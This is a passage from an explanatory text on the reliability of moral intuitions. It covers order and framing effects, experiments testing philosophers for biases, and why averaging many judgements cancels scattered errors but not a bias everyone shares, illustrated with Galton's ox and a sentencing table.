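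Reading order influenced which of their beliefs people gave up, even though it has no bearing on how wrong either act is. This order effect may look less irrational than the framing effect, because a person who has just condemned pushing the hiker, and then reads about the switch, may notice that both acts kill one person to save five and rate them alike for consistency, which is how case-by-case reasoning is supposed to work. But people who read about the switch first mostly did not carry their tolerance of it over to pushing.

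The order in which philosophers read cases may also affect the principles they accept. In 2012 Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that 62 per cent of philosophers who read the Switch case first endorsed the doctrine of double effect, compared with 46 per cent of those who read the Push case first. In their version, the doctrine holds that killing one person as a means of saving others is worse than killing one as a side effect. The later experiment did not reproduce this difference; its figures were 59 and 62 per cent.

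Other tests of philosophers have had mixed results. In *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011) measured people's knowledge of the free will debate and found that expertise did not remove the influence of extraversion on their judgements. Daily Nous' *Philosophers, Concepts, and Cognitive Biases* reports an experiment in which philosophers were better than psychology undergraduates at ignoring a word's usual associations when the context ruled them out, but were just as prone to a related bias. In 2022, Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann tested ethicists for five well-known biases and found that they showed some of them, but did slightly better than laypeople in some cases.

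The expertise defence is therefore weak for the kinds of case that psychologists have tested most. This is plausibly because ethicists never find out whether their verdicts on trolley cases were right, whereas weather forecasters learn every morning whether it rained. An ethicist's colleagues may also share her mistakes. She can still become expert at drawing distinctions and spotting invalid arguments, because other people can point out her errors there.

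### How much unreliability matters

McDonald and colleagues use the framing evidence to argue against intuitionists such as Audi, who think we can be justified in believing some moral claims without support from other beliefs. If a way of forming beliefs gives opposite answers to the same question, at least one answer is wrong. If this happens often enough, we should not trust beliefs formed that way without independent confirmation. McDonald and colleagues accept that moral beliefs can still be justified, but only through inference.

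Demaree-Cotton's *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (2016) pooled earlier experiments and concluded that about 80 per cent of moral intuitions do not change with the framing. McDonald and colleagues reply that a comparison between groups cannot show this. If 60 per cent of one group approve of an act under one wording and 40 per cent of a different group approve under the other, it could be that only 20 per cent of people would change their answer, or that everybody would, with 60 per cent changing in one direction and 40 per cent in the other. To find out, one has to give both wordings to the same people. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's *Moral framing effects within subjects* did this for four types of framing and concluded that the results strengthened the case against the reliability of our moral judgements.

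Even if most verdicts survive a change of wording, the change may affect how firmly people hold them. James Andow argues in *Reliable but not home free?* (2016) that this alone is a problem for moral philosophy. Someone who seeks reflective equilibrium will usually keep the beliefs she is surest of. If wording affects how sure she is, it can affect which theory she ends up with.

McDonald and colleagues accept that science cannot determine how much unreliability is too much, since that depends on what is at stake. They must also assume that wording and order make no moral difference, which nearly everyone accepts but no experiment established. The critics are using a very secure judgement to cast doubt on less secure ones, as Singer did with the footbridge. This is reasonable, but it could not show that all moral judgement is unreliable. Inference does not avoid the problem either, because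 a person who supports her verdict with an argument still has to judge the premises.

Much of this would not have surprised Ross, who claimed no certainty about conflicts of duty. The experiments mostly concern such conflicts, so they are evidence against certainty about them, but they do not show that a careful opinion is no better than a guess.

### Scatter and shared bias

Combining unreliable individual judgements can produce an accurate one. In 1907 the English scientist Francis Galton examined 787 guesses at the weight of an ox at a country fair. Many were far from the right answer, 1,198 pounds, but their average was within a pound or so of it. Errors tend to cancel out if they are independent and fall equally above and below the truth.

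Averaging does not cancel errors that everybody makes in the same direction. Suppose the right sentence for some crime is 60 months, and five judges propose 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80. Their average is right. Now suppose all five also overestimate how dangerous such offenders are, which adds 12 months to each sentence. They propose 52, 62, 72, 82 and 92, and the average is 72. The judges are just as far apart as before, so a measure of disparity would be the same in both cases.

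If judges' sentences have a standard deviation of s and their average is wrong by b, the typical error of a panel of n independent judges is √(b² + s²/n). Adding judges reduces only s²/n. In the table, s is 20 months.

| Number of judges | Typical error with no shared bias | Typical error with a shared bias of 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 months | 23.3 months |
| 4 | 10.0 months | 15.6 months |
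| 25 | 4.0 months | 12.6 months |
| 100 | 2.0 months | 12.2 months |

Averaging would therefore help with much of the disagreement Clancy and colleagues found among judges, if the right sentence lies near the middle of what they propose. It would not help with a framing effect if everyone read the same wording. When 79 per cent of philosophers choose the gamble after reading about deaths, asking more philosophers the same question will produce about the same percentage. Researchers could show people both wordings and average the answers, but this gives the right result only if the two wordings push people equally far in opposite directions. They would also have to know which feature of the question is misleading people.

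Weighing the ox would reveal any bias shared by the people who guessed its weight. In ethics, people can detect a shared bias only by relying on other judgements, as critics of the crack cocaine sentencing ratio did when they pointed to the similarity of crack and powder cocaine. Rewording a question would not reveal some biases, such as those produced by the evolutionary influences that Street describes, which would affect everyone.

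The average of Adam's limit of two hours of pain and Ruth's limit of five is three and a half hours. If there is a right limit and people's errors fall evenly around it, the average answer of a thousand careful people would be close to right. But if everyone in their society takes promises too seriously, the average will be too high, and polling more people will not correct it.
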